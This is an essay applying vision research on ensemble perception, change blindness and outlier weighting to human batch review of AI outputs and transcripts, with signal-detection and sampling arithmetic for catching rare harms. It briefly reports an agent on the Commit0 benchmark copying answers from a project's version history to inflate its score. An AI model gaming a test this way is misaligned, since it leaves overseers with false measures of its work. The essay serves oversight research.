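# Ensemble Perception, Change Blindness and the Batch Review of AI Behavior

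## Batch review and the arithmetic of rare behavior

In batch review, one person, the reviewer, judges many AI outputs together or in quick succession, as a grid, list, queue or summary. People work this way because AI systems now produce more than anyone can read closely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes AI agents whose intermediate steps alone arrive faster than a user can meaningfully review them. Most of the output is harmless, so a reviewer looking for harmful behavior has to find a few cases among a great many ordinary ones.

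Two findings from the psychology of vision bear on that task. Ensemble perception is the ability to take in group properties of many items, such as their average, at a glance. *Ensemble averaging* reports that observers judge such properties accurately even from a brief display, but have severely limited conscious access to the individual items. Change blindness is the failure to notice a change between two views that is obvious once someone points it out. *Detecting multiple simultaneous and sequential feature changes* notes that in the usual experiment, a blank screen flashes between the two views, and observers often need ten seconds or more to find the difference.

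### The forms of batch review

The grid is the form of batch review most like the displays used in vision experiments. Image generators such as Midjourney and DALL·E often show several candidate pictures side by side, as Chen and Jiao (2026) note in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, and someone checking generated pictures for forbidden content can use the same layout. Because every picture is on the screen at once, the reviewer can form an impression of the whole set before looking closely at any one.

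A list of chat replies works differently because the reviewer has to read or at least skim it, so any general impression forms over minutes. Still, after twenty polite answers to similar questions, the reviewer may have a sense of what the twenty-first will contain.

Reviewers usually receive agent transcripts as a queue. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps, and its transcript is the full record of that work. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) list the typical contents as instructions, replies, reasoning, tool calls, the tools' responses and error messages. They call reading everything in a large collection impractical and advise sampling, and for some transcripts they suggest reading only the beginning and the end. A monitor, which is an AI model that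 reads transcripts and flags suspicious ones for people, often determines what enters the queue. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50.

In code review, the reviewer sees the old lines and the new ones, and the software colors whatever differs. This removes the hardest part of the change-blindness task, finding where the change is. The coloring doesn't help with a line that should have changed and didn't, or with a small edit whose effect appears in another file.

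A dashboard shows reviewers scores instead of outputs, which can hide how an agent got its score. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from the Commit0 benchmark, in which an agent has to rewrite code that was removed from a software project. The model MiniMax-M2.5 scored 50.0%, but the project's version history still contained the original code, and the agent had been looking it up and copying it. After the benchmark's maintainers closed the loophole, the score fell to 18.8%. A reviewer who saw only the first score could not have known that the agent had copied code.

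### How a harmful output escapes

A harmful output can get past review because it never reached a person, because the reviewer didn't notice it, or because the reviewer noticed it and thought it was harmless. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists matching preconditions for successful monitoring. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to detect it and interpret it correctly.

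Outputs that never reach a person are common in software. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents had submitted to projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. About 61% received no review, and AI agents alone reviewed most of the others. The paper's counts imply that a person took part in reviewing roughly 16%, though the true share may be higher because a developer can read a change without leaving a trace. Human-written code also gets little human review. In projects with both kinds of pull request, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. Sampling and flagging also leave some outputs unseen, by design, and a reviewer who reads only the first and last pages of a transcript will miss damage the agent did in the middle.

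Perception research is mainly relevant to harmful outputs that appear on the screen but go unnoticed. A reviewer might scroll past the one odd picture in a grid, or compare two versions of a file and miss the altered line. The layout of the display, the pace of work and the similarity of the surrounding items could all affect whether the reviewer notices, and experimenters can vary each of them.

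Reviewers fail to recognize harm mostly because they lack the relevant knowledge. Zhong and colleagues showed an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, an agent's use of "git log", a command that lists a project's past changes. Some agents had used it to find the answer to their task. The judge called the command "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit. A human reviewer may also not know that the history contains the answer, and rearranging the screen would not supply that knowledge.

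Eye tracking offers a rough way to tell oversight from misjudgment in radiology. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes work by Harold Kundel and colleagues, who tracked clinicians' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of misses the clinician never looked at the nodule, and in 25% they looked at it only briefly. In the remaining 45% they looked at it for a long time or repeatedly but still did not report it. This suggests that a little over half the misses were failures to notice. These percentages come from one task with one familiar target, and gaze is an indirect sign of noticing, so there is no reason to expect the same split among AI transcripts. A cruder check that needs no eye tracker is to show the reviewer the missed output again, alone. If the reviewer now calls it harmful, the earlier miss was probably an oversight.

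### Hits, misses and false alarms

Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain what the reviewer is looking for. Suppose a reviewer goes through 10,000 outputs of which 10 are harmful, a prevalence of one in 1,000, with these invented but not outlandish results:

| | Reported as harmful | Passed as harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 7 (hits) | 3 (misses) | 10 |
| Harmless outputs | 200 (false alarms) | 9,790 (correct rejections) | 9,990 |

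This reviewer has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, but about 97% of the outputs they report are harmless because harmless outputs are so numerous. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide than these rates, because this reviewer is right 98% of the time, while a reviewer who reported nothing would be right 99.9% of the time.

Signal detection theory offers a better description. In its simplest form, each output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of harm, and the amounts for harmless and harmful outputs form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations, the definition in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer demands before reporting anything. *Measuring the Human Contribution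 When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which treats the checking of AI work as a detection task, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.02) is −2.05. The reviewer in the table has a d′ of about 2.6 and a criterion c of about 0.76. A criterion of zero is neutral, and a positive one means the reviewer leans toward letting things pass.

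The two quantities call for different remedies. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models that accept or reject other systems' recommendations, notes that a judge's accuracy can change because the judge sees the difference better or because it has become more suspicious. If the reviewer in the table moved to a neutral criterion with no gain in sensitivity, hits would rise from 7 to 9 and false alarms from 200 to nearly 1,000.

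Whether that trade is worth making depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Ignoring any reward for correct answers, the best threshold is the ratio of harmless to harmful outputs divided by how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, there are 999 harmless outputs for each harmful one. A reviewer who considers both errors equally bad should therefore report an output only when the evidence is at least 999 times as likely to appear in a harmful output as in a harmless one. The reviewer in the table reports at a ratio of about 7, which is sensible if a miss is about 140 times as bad as a false alarm. This calculation describes an ideal reviewer, but rarity also affects human reviewers. *Visual Illusions in Radiology* reports that radiologists can miss more abnormalities when abnormalities are rare.

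Rare targets also make the hit rate itself hard to measure. If a reviewer catches seven targets out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from about 35% to 93%. With so few cases, the observed rate is often exactly 0 or 1, where z is infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of targets, so ten out of ten counts as 95%. Collecting more cases is slow. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) sought 100 confirmed violations to test its automated scanners. A plain random sample was expected to contain too few, so the plan was for people to grade 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. Reaching 100 was still difficult, and the estimates of how much the scanners caught remained imprecise.

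### The chance of a catch

Sampling limits what a reviewer can find, however perceptive they are. If one output in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer takes 200 at random, the probability that all 200 are harmless is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. Even a reviewer who notices every harmful output would therefore find at least one in only about 18% of such batches.

If the reviewer catches 70% of the harmful outputs that appear, each output drawn has a 0.001 × 0.7 = 0.0007 probability of leading to a catch. The chance of at least one catch in the batch is then 1 − 0.9993²⁰⁰, or about 13%. For a 95% chance of at least one catch, a perfect reviewer needs about 3,000 outputs and the 70% reviewer needs about 4,300.

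At these low rates, the result depends almost entirely on the number of outputs shown multiplied by the hit rate. Someone who reads 400 outputs and catches 35% of the harmful ones does no better than someone who reads 200 and catches 70%. A grid or summary that doubles a reviewer's pace therefore helps only if the hit rate falls by less than half, and counting outputs per hour doesn't measure the hit rate.

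Raising the prevalence of harmful transcripts in the queue has a far larger effect. If a monitor flags transcripts accurately enough that one in 20 flagged transcripts is harmful, the same reviewer, who catches 70% of the harmful transcripts they read, needs to read only about 85 flagged transcripts for a 95% chance of catching at least one. The reviewer still won't see anything the monitor failed to flag.

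### The rule of three

Reviewers often finish a batch without finding anything. By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no cases, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n. At a rate p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, which is about 3/n because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons who had not yet met a particular complication to remember the rule, for n above 30.

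So 200 clean outputs are compatible with a harmful rate of up to 1.5%, fifteen times the rate in the example above. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 test prompts, the upper bound on its harmful rate is 0.57%. A model that gives one harmful response in 1,000 would pass such a test 59% of the time.

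Those figures assume that whoever scores the outputs misses nothing. If a reviewer misses some harmful outputs, a clean batch limits only the rate of harm that the reviewer would have caught, and the bound on the true rate rises to about 3/(n × hit rate). For the 70% reviewer, the bound is 2.1% from 200 clean outputs and 0.14% from 3,000, compared with 0.10% from 3,000 for a perfect reviewer. If the hit rate is really 35%, which is still plausible after seven catches out of ten, the bound from 200 outputs is 4.3%. The hit rate has to be measured separately from the clean batch, for instance with seeded cases, which are known examples of harmful behavior placed in the queue to see whether reviewers catch them.

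An average hit rate can also hide a blind spot. A reviewer who catches every crude offense but never recognizes a certain subtle one may well score 70% overall. The hit rate for the subtle offense is still zero, so no number of clean batches puts an upper limit on how often it occurs.

The formula also assumes that outputs are independent and drawn at random from the stream the conclusion is about. Kaur shows that when outputs come in groups of ten with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, 200 of them carry about as much information as 105 independent ones. A sample from a different stream, such as test prompts, doesn't put an upper limit on the rate of a behavior in real use without some further argument connecting the two streams.

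Even a sound bound on the rate of harmful outputs may still allow a lot of harm, because deployed systems handle far more queries than anyone tests beforehand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts from this difference in scale. If a perfect reviewer finds no harmful outputs among 3,000, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 harmful outputs in a million.

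## Experiments on how people summarize a set at a glance

A summary statistic is a single value that describes a set, such as its average. In *Ensemble Perception*, Whitney and Yamanashi Leib (2018) count a judgment as ensemble perception only if the observer combines at least two items and can report such a statistic or use it to tell two sets apart. The observer doesn't need to recognize any of the items. Most of the evidence comes from displays of circles, tilted patches and faces, and researchers still disagree about how much of a display goes into the average.

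### The founding experiments

Ariely (2001), in *Seeing Sets*, showed two undergraduates sets of 4, 8, 12 or 16 spots for half a second each. Every set contained spots of four sizes. Each size was 5% larger than the next smaller one in the "similar" sets and 40% larger in the "dissimilar" sets. A single test spot then appeared. In one task the observers judged whether it was larger or smaller than the average size in the set, and in another whether it had been in the set.

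They judged the average accurately. The threshold, the difference at which they answered correctly about 84% of the time, was 4–6% of the spot's size for similar spots and 6–12% for dissimilar ones. They did no worse with 16 spots than with four.

Ariely's observers knew almost nothing about the individual spots in a set. If a spot's size fell within the set's range, they were about as likely to say it had been in the set when it hadn't as when it had. This happened even with sets of four spots, and even though the spots that hadn't appeared differed in size from those that had by at least 18%, roughly three times the smallest difference people could see in sets of identical spots. When Ariely showed observers one spot from the set beside one that wasn't and made them choose which had appeared, they did barely better than chance.

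Chong and Treisman (2003), in *Representation of statistical properties*, showed five people two sets of 12 circles side by side for a fifth of a second and asked which side had the larger average size. The observers were right 75% of the time when the averages differed by 6–8% in diameter. They needed about the same difference to compare two single circles. The difference they needed rose to only about 10% with a two-second delay between the sets, and to only about 8% when the exposure was shortened from a second to 50 milliseconds.

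An observer might do this without averaging, for example by comparing the largest circle on each side. Chong and Treisman therefore gave the two sides different mixtures of sizes. In one pairing, one side had 12 identical circles and the other six small and six large, so the mixed side always contained the largest circle, whatever its average. Across all pairings of different mixtures, the threshold was about 10%, compared with 8% when both sides had the same mixture.

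The "average size" of two circles can mean their average diameter or their average area. When Chong and Treisman asked students to adjust a circle to the average size of two others, the students chose sizes between these two averages. For circles 10 and 20 mm across, that means a diameter between 15 and 15.8 mm.

Parkes and colleagues (2001) showed observers small striped patches in their peripheral vision, so close together that they could not tell how any one patch was tilted, a kind of interference called crowding. Chong and Treisman recount that observers could still reliably estimate the average tilt. However, Li, Hansmann-Roth and colleagues (2024) report that averaging does not explain crowding when all the patches have the same tilt.

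Haberman and Whitney (2007) extended the work to faces. According to *Stay calm in crowds*, participants saw 4 or 16 faces for two seconds, then accurately judged whether a single face was happier or sadder than the average of the crowd. Whitney and Yamanashi Leib add that in the 2007 and 2009 studies people could also judge the average gender of a crowd, and that displays as short as 50 milliseconds could be enough. People were less sensitive to crowds of upside-down or scrambled faces. Since turning a picture upside down leaves its light and dark areas intact, this suggests that people were averaging the faces as faces.

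### Why averaging works

Suppose four circles are 20, 24, 28 and 32 mm across, and an observer sees them as 23, 22, 25 and 33 mm. Each estimate is off by 1 to 3 mm. The estimates average 25.75 mm, 0.25 mm from the true average of 26 mm, because the overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel.

If the errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ, their variances add, so the sum of n estimates has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average has variance σ²/n and standard deviation σ/√n. An observer who misjudges single circles by 12% will misjudge the average of four circles by 6%, nine by 4% and 16 by 3%.

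Alvarez (2011), in *Representing multiple objects as an ensemble enhances visual cognition*, points out that averaging helps less when the errors are correlated. Dim light, for instance, might make every circle look a little small. If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. With a correlation of 0.2, the observer in the example misjudges the average of 16 circles by 6% instead of 3%, and adding more circles can't bring the error below about 5.4%.

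Averaging could thus produce good knowledge of a set from poor knowledge of its members. Ariely tested whether this could explain the whole gap by simulating an observer who made the same percentage error on every circle. The error had to be 12% to match the human results for the average, but 40% to match the human failures on membership. Averaging out errors therefore explained only part of the gap, at least in these two observers.

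Ariely's observers also gained surprisingly little from larger sets. By the formula, going from four circles to 16 should halve the error. Alvarez suggests that people spread their attention more thinly over a larger set, so they see each item less precisely. If the error per circle were 10% in a set of four and 20% in a set of 16, the error of the average would be 5% in both. But it would be a coincidence if the loss of precision exactly offset the benefit of averaging more items. People may instead never use more than a few of the items.

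### How many items go into the average

Myczek and Simons made that case in *Better than average* (2008), using simulations that Chong, Joo and colleagues (2008) describe in a reply. Averaging a small sample from each display was enough to match the accuracy in published experiments. For most displays the sample was one to four items, few enough for ordinary focused attention. For the rest, Myczek and Simons proposed shortcuts that needed no more than four items.

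A calculation with Ariely's displays shows how strong the argument is. The table gives the error an observer would make by picking one or two of 16 spots at random and measuring only those, perfectly.

| Set | Error using one spot | Error using two spots | Threshold of Ariely's observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar spots | 5.5% | 3.7% | 4–6% |
| Dissimilar spots | 38% | 26% | 6–12% |

In the similar sets, the spots differ so little that any one of them is close to the average. In the dissimilar sets, random sampling does far worse than people did. To match those results, Myczek and Simons needed an observer who picked the largest and smallest spots and averaged them. They argued only that people could do this, in which case the data gave no reason to assume a special averaging process.

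Ariely (2008), in a reply also titled *Better than average*, called the model an "intriguing existence proof" but wanted simulations that covered more phenomena and represented errors of judgment more accurately. In one of Chong and colleagues' new experiments, eight participants judged which side of a display had the larger average circle size when they could see one, two or all eight of the circles on each side. Scored against the full display, they were right 62% of the time with one circle per side, 67% with two (the simulations had predicted 74.5%) and 83% with all eight. Scored against only the visible circles, they were right at least 83% of the time in every condition, so their lower scores with one or two circles reflected how poorly those samples represented the full set.

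Another experiment tested whether participants were using the shortcut of comparing the largest circle on each side. On half the trials, the largest circle overall was on the side with the smaller average, so the shortcut would have given the wrong answer. Participants got 82% of these trials right, compared with 78% of the trials on which the shortcut worked.

Chong and colleagues also randomly mixed three kinds of display that would each have required a different sampling strategy. Accuracy was 79.9% when the kind of display had just changed and 82.5% when it had not, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is the weakest of their results, because an experiment with only seven participants could easily have missed a modest drop in accuracy from switching strategies.

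Together, these experiments make it unlikely that people rely on the simplest shortcuts. They don't establish that people average the whole set, since someone who sampled four circles per side could also do well. Chong and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to design a test that requires sampling more than four or five circles, because a sample's average quickly approaches the set's average as the sample grows.

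Crowded patches offer better evidence for pooling because observers can't pick out individual items to sample. Alvarez also cites work in which people judged the center of a scattered group of objects so precisely that they must have used at least eight of them.

How people spread their attention also affects their judgments. In earlier work that Chong and colleagues summarize, participants judged circle sizes while doing one of two search tasks. One required them to check items one by one, and the other let them take in the whole display at once. They judged averages better during the whole-display search, even though they saw the display for less time, and individual sizes better during the item-by-item search. If people estimated averages by sampling a few items, it is hard to see why a shorter look and more widely spread attention would help. The result also suggests that people look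 at a set differently when judging its average than when judging its members.

Whitney and Yamanashi Leib compared estimates from 21 publications and found that the number of items people combine grows roughly as the square root of the number on display. Their fitted curve gives about five items out of 16 and 14 out of 100. These are effective numbers, meaning how many items an ideal observer would need to perform as well as people did. A person who used all 16 items imperfectly could get the same score as one who used five perfectly, so the curve doesn't settle the dispute over whether people use all the items or only some. It does show that people don't make full use of a large set.

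A single unusual item is easy to miss under either account. If an observer pools 16 circles equally, one circle with twice the usual diameter raises the average by about 6%, close to the smallest difference that Chong and Treisman's observers could reliably detect. If the observer samples four circles at random, the sample will omit the unusual one three times out of four. These calculations leave out the chance that the unusual circle attracts attention by itself, and the evidence that people give outliers less weight when they judge the average.

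### Variance, range and the individual items

People can judge both the average of a set and how much its items vary. Whitney and Yamanashi Leib describe an experiment by Haberman and colleagues (2015) in which observers looked at up to 16 faces for a second and then matched the amount of variation in the crowd. The observers could distinguish many degrees of variation, rather than only telling uniform crowds from mixed ones. In principle, this ability helps people find odd items, because they can tell whether an item is unusually far from the average only if they know how much the items normally differ. But the more the items differ, the less precisely people know the average, as Ariely's thresholds for similar and dissimilar spots illustrate.

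Ariely's observers had some sense of the range, since they accepted test spots from inside it more often than spots from outside. Sama, Srikanthan and colleagues (2021), in *Global and local interference effects in ensemble encoding*, examined this in six experiments with about 25 participants each. Participants usually saw eight triangles for 400 milliseconds, with their directions spaced 20 degrees apart. At first, the directions of single triangles seemed to interfere with judgments of the average, as if participants had stored the triangles separately. Further tests showed that the range of the set explained the effect better. Participants could not tell triangles they had seen from unseen ones within the range.

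A person who remembers only the average and range of a set can still reject an item that lies far outside it, and so may appear to remember the individual members. Sama and colleagues argue that studies reporting memory for individual items had not tested for this, because they had not compared members with unseen items from within the range.

*Individual Faces Were Not Discarded During Extracting Mean Emotion Representations* provides evidence on the other side, using a similar membership task with emotional faces. It reports that, with small sets, shorter exposures made people's knowledge of individual faces less precise but did not affect their knowledge of the average. The paper suggests that this difference may reflect two separate processes.

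Ariely speculated that the visual system discards information about individuals once it has summarized the set. Alvarez suggests instead that the information survives but is too noisy to identify any individual. When Alvarez and Oliva tested how well people judged the positions of objects, accuracy on individual items fully predicted accuracy on the group, even when the individual judgments looked close to chance. This result fits Alvarez's account but conflicts with Ariely's simulation. The answer may depend on which property people judge.

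People can summarize items that they cannot report. Whitney and Yamanashi Leib describe a 2011 experiment by Haberman and Whitney in which four faces in a crowd changed expression between two displays. Participants performed at chance when asked to locate any one of the changed faces, but better than chance when asked which crowd was happier.

It is less clear whether people perceive the shape of a distribution, such as whether the sizes form one cluster or two. In Chong and Treisman's work, thresholds rose slightly when the two sides had different mixtures, so the mixture has some effect on the judgment, but this does not show that people can report it. Whitney and Yamanashi Leib consider it unresolved whether people extract statistics beyond the variance, such as kurtosis, which reflects how often extreme values occur.

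People can also summarize more than one group in a display. Chong and Treisman (2005) mixed red and green circles and found that observers judged the average size of one color about as well when they were told which color to judge after the display disappeared as when they were told beforehand. Later experiments reviewed by Whitney and Yamanashi Leib extended this to as many as four groups but found that people did better when they could give one group their full attention.

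### Limits of the displays and tasks

Many of these experiments had very few observers. Ariely's had two, and Chong and Treisman's main experiments had five, including Chong. Each observer completed hundreds of trials, so the individual thresholds are fairly precise, but we can learn little from such small samples about how much people differ. The basic finding has stronger support than these samples alone provide, because many laboratories have since found accurate averaging with other observers and other kinds of items.

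The simplicity of the displays is a more serious obstacle to applying the results to AI outputs. Ariely chose spots of different sizes because they don't fall into distinct categories, and noted that people may remember much more about an item that catches their eye or that they can name, such as a familiar person in a crowd. People can usually name what is in a generated image. A reviewer who sees 15 landscapes and a handgun may well remember the handgun, so Ariely's experiment, in which people remembered almost nothing about individual items, is probably a poor guide to what reviewers remember from such a grid. It may be a better guide for pictures that differ only by degree, such as 16 portraits of which one is slightly more sexualized than the rest.

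Reviewers can also usually look for longer than the observers in these experiments could, and can go back to any picture in a grid. Most of the displays lasted between 50 milliseconds and two seconds, so the observers had to answer from memory. The experiments therefore apply most directly to a reviewer's first glance, and to reviewers who work so fast that they look only once.

The observers' task also differed from a reviewer's. Experimenters asked them for the average, which depends on every item, so they had a reason to spread their attention over the whole set. A reviewer looking for harm has to find the one item that matters and ignore the others. Someone who is excellent at judging the average of 16 faces might be good or bad at finding the single threatening one, and we cannot predict their success at that search from their threshold for judging averages.

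## Experiments on the odd item in a set

An outlier is an item far from the rest of its set on the property that people are judging. Vision researchers have reported three results about outliers that seem hard to reconcile. When people judge the average of a set, they often give an outlier less weight than the other items, an effect called outlier discounting. In other experiments, people give the most eye-catching items extra weight. People also detect some odd items immediately, however many other items surround them, an effect called pop-out.

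### What a weight means

Suppose a reviewer glances at twelve outputs. Eleven deserve a harm rating of 1 and one deserves a 9. If output i has rating xᵢ and weight wᵢ, the reviewer's overall impression is the weighted mean:

impression = Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ

With equal weights, the average impression is (11 + 9)/12, or 1.67. If the harmful output has a weight of 0.3 and the others keep a weight of 1, the average falls to (11 + 2.7)/11.3, or 1.21. If the harmful output instead has a weight of 3, the average rises to (11 + 27)/14, or 2.71. That is still close to the harmless end of the scale, so the average is not a good way to detect the harmful output even when that output has much more weight than the others.

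Experimenters work in the other direction, inferring the weight from judged averages over many displays. A viewer who gives the outlier a weight of 0.3 every time reports 1.21. A viewer who counts it fully in 32% of displays and leaves it out of the rest also reports 1.21 on average, but may have missed it about two times out of three. Iakovlev (2024) explains in *The contribution of individual items to the global ensemble representation* that these cases are hard to separate with models of averaging, because an item that enters the average half the time at full weight contributes as much overall as one that always enters at half weight.

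### Evidence that people discount outliers

Haberman and Whitney (2010) showed people groups of 12 faces, two of which had expressions very different from the rest, such as two happy faces in a mostly sad group. Participants adjusted a single face to match the group's average expression. *The Outlier Paradox* (Epstein, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, 2020) says the responses indicated that participants were filtering the two deviant faces out of their estimates. Iakovlev adds that the deviant faces still had a small effect. Participants could not locate or identify these faces, so they probably did not leave them out on purpose.

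In *Robust averaging during perceptual judgment*, de Gardelle and Summerfield (2011) found that people also discount extreme items in other averaging tasks, and compared this to a statistician excluding an outlier. In their model, the observer converts each item into the log odds of one answer over the other, such as "more red than blue", and adds these up. If the log odds level off toward the extremes, a very red item adds hardly more than a fairly red one. When van den Berg and Ma (2012) disputed that robust averaging is optimal, de Gardelle and Summerfield replied that cognitive scientists ultimately want models that predict human behavior, and that theirs did.

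An ideal observer would give equally reliable items equal weight, so discounting outliers wastes information. *Robust averaging protects decisions from noise in neural computations* argues that doing so has a compensating benefit. The paper also describes an outlying feature as one that is unusual compared with those in recent trials, so what people treat as deviant may depend on recent displays as well as the current one.

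Epstein and colleagues used tilted lines to test whether people discount the odd items in a set. They showed 26 students 12 lines for a fifth of a second, then asked them to adjust a line to the average tilt of the whole set. In half the displays, two lines were tilted about 72 degrees away from the average of the other ten, whose tilts spanned only about 22 degrees. Those two lines would shift a plain average of the angles by 12 degrees. The students' answers clustered more tightly around the average of the ten ordinary lines than around the average of all twelve.

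Participants discounted the outliers only partly. Their answers were less precise than for sets without outliers and were biased toward the outliers, although this bias was statistically clear only for outliers on one side.

Outliers also widen the range of a set, which by itself makes averaging harder. In a second experiment, Epstein and colleagues therefore added sets without outliers, in which the lines were spread evenly over the same wide range. The 16 participants judged these sets less precisely than the sets with outliers. Overall variability doesn't explain the difference, because the standard deviation, calculated from the angles used, is about 26 degrees for an evenly spread set and 28 for a set with outliers. Participants apparently benefited from being able to separate two stray lines from a tight group of ten.

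### How the average can exclude an item that it defines

An item is an outlier because it is far from the average. People would seemingly need to know the average before they could discount the outlier, but by then the outlier would already have affected the average.

Epstein and colleagues propose that the visual system computes the average repeatedly. In the twelve-output example, a first pass with equal weights gives an average of 1.67. The harmful output is 7.33 away from that average and the others are 0.67 away. Cutting the harmful output's weight to 0.3 moves the average to 1.21. The harmful output is then 7.79 away and the others 0.21, so it stands out more and the next pass can reduce its weight again.

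If this is right, people who see a set for less time should be more influenced by its outliers. In a third experiment, Epstein and colleagues covered the lines with a jumble of other lines after 50, 100, 200, 300 or 500 milliseconds, to interrupt visual processing. The 26 participants' answers leaned toward the outliers at every duration up to 300 milliseconds, but not detectably at 500. However, even at 50 milliseconds the answers were closer to the average of the ordinary lines, so if repeated passes are responsible, they must begin very quickly.

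Iakovlev tested another explanation, a model by Utochkin, Choi and Chong that requires no repeated passes. In this model, each line excites neurons that respond to similar tilts, and neurons that cover a larger part of the visual field add up this activity. Ten similar lines produce one tall hump of activity, while two deviant lines produce a small hump elsewhere. If people perceive the peak of the tall hump as the average tilt, the deviant lines barely affect that average, and the brain doesn't have to identify them first.

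To test the model, Iakovlev and Utochkin showed people sets of triangles whose directions formed a lopsided distribution, with many near one value and a tail to one side. People's estimates shifted toward the most common direction, and shifted further when the distribution was more lopsided. The model predicted this well, but so did a rival model in which people sample some items and give less weight to those far from the center. The experiments therefore don't show how discounting works. Adding up activity once also doesn't explain why outliers lose influence over half a second. It could if the signal from each line became more precise with time, as Epstein and colleagues suggest it might.

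Discounting also occurs when people see items one after another. Zhang and Emmanouil (2025), in *Outlier Discounting in Temporal Ensembles*, showed people 12 lines, two of them outliers, either together or in sequence. People discounted the outliers by a similar amount in both cases, but less when the outliers came late in the sequence. Changing the delay before people answered made no difference. Adding more ordinary lines after the late outliers restored the discounting, which suggests that people discount an item more once later items confirm that it is unusual. An odd chat reply at the end of a list might therefore affect a reviewer's overall impression more than one in the middle, although reading replies is very different from watching lines.

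### Evidence that salient items get extra weight

Kanaya, Hayashi and Whitney (2018), in *Exaggerated groups*, showed sets of 1, 4, 8 or 14 flickering discs to about 20 people for three seconds and asked them to judge the discs' average size or flicker rate. People overestimated both averages, and the overestimate tended to grow with the number of discs.

Kanaya and colleagues suggest that people give most weight to the most salient items in a set, and that the number of these items is roughly the square root of the set's size. That would be two discs in a set of four and about four in a set of 14. The full set of 14 discs was spaced from seven steps below the average size to seven above, with none at the average, so the largest four average 5.5 steps above it. If four discs are drawn at random from the 14, the largest two average only about 3.3 steps above it. Favoring the largest discs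 therefore produces a bigger overestimate in a bigger set.

The researchers also tested whether people give higher answers simply because they see more discs. They found no difference in the judged average between one disc and four identical discs, but people overestimated the average again when the four discs varied widely. In a separate search task, people found the largest disc and the fastest-flickering disc more quickly than the others, which supports the idea that these discs attracted attention.

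*The Crowd Emotion Amplification Effect* (Goldenberg, Weisz and colleagues, 2021) found a similar effect with faces. In the first study, 50 people saw one to 12 faces for a second, with expressions ranging from neutral to either very angry or very happy. They then adjusted a face to show the average emotion. Their estimates were 2.87 points too high on average on a scale from 1 to 50, and the excess grew with the number of faces. Estimates were too high even for single faces, which the researchers traced to the influence of preceding trials. The increase with the number of faces is therefore better evidence of extra weighting than the overall figure.

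More viewing time didn't correct the error. In a second study with another 50 people, the overestimate was about the same after 1.4 seconds as after one second, and 0.65 points larger after 1.8 seconds. A third study tracked people's eyes as they looked at 12 faces. On average, they looked directly at only about three. They were no more likely to look at an emotional face than a neutral one, but they stayed on emotional faces longer. Their estimates correlated more strongly with the average of the faces they had looked at, weighted by viewing time (0.45), than with the true average of all 12 (0.26).

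An item that stands out can also influence a judgment more than the others, even when the feature that makes it stand out is irrelevant. Iakovlev and Utochkin asked people to judge the average direction of a set of large and small triangles. Their answers leaned toward the direction of the large triangles, but less than they would have if people had ignored the small ones. A reviewer's general impression of a grid might likewise depend too much on the brightest or busiest pictures, whether or not those are the harmful ones.

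Instructions can have the same effect as salience. Iakovlev describes an experiment by de Fockert and Marchant (2008) in which people looked at nine circles and had to find either the largest or the smallest before judging the average. Those looking for the largest circle tended to choose a higher average, and those looking for the smallest a lower one. This suggests that a reviewer searching for harm may not discount a harmful output the way someone asked only for an average would.

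### When an odd item pops out

Researchers usually test for pop-out by adding items to a display and measuring how long people take to find a target. If each added item lengthens the search by 30 milliseconds, going from four items to 14 adds 300 milliseconds. If the target pops out, the search time hardly changes.

In Kanaya and colleagues' search task, the fastest-flickering disc popped out. The largest disc did not, because people took longer to find it when there were more discs, though they still found it faster than smaller targets. But the largest discs still seemed to get extra weight in the average, so an item doesn't have to pop out to have more influence than the others.

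*Comparing set summary statistics and outlier pop out in vision* (Hochstein, Pavlovskaya and colleagues, 2018) compared averaging and outlier detection using the same kind of display. Observers saw two clouds of tilted bars. In one experiment they reported which cloud was tilted further clockwise on average, and in another they reported which cloud contained a bar with an outlying tilt. Their success depended mainly on how far apart the averages were in the first task, and on how far the outlier's tilt fell outside the range of the other bars in its cloud in the second.

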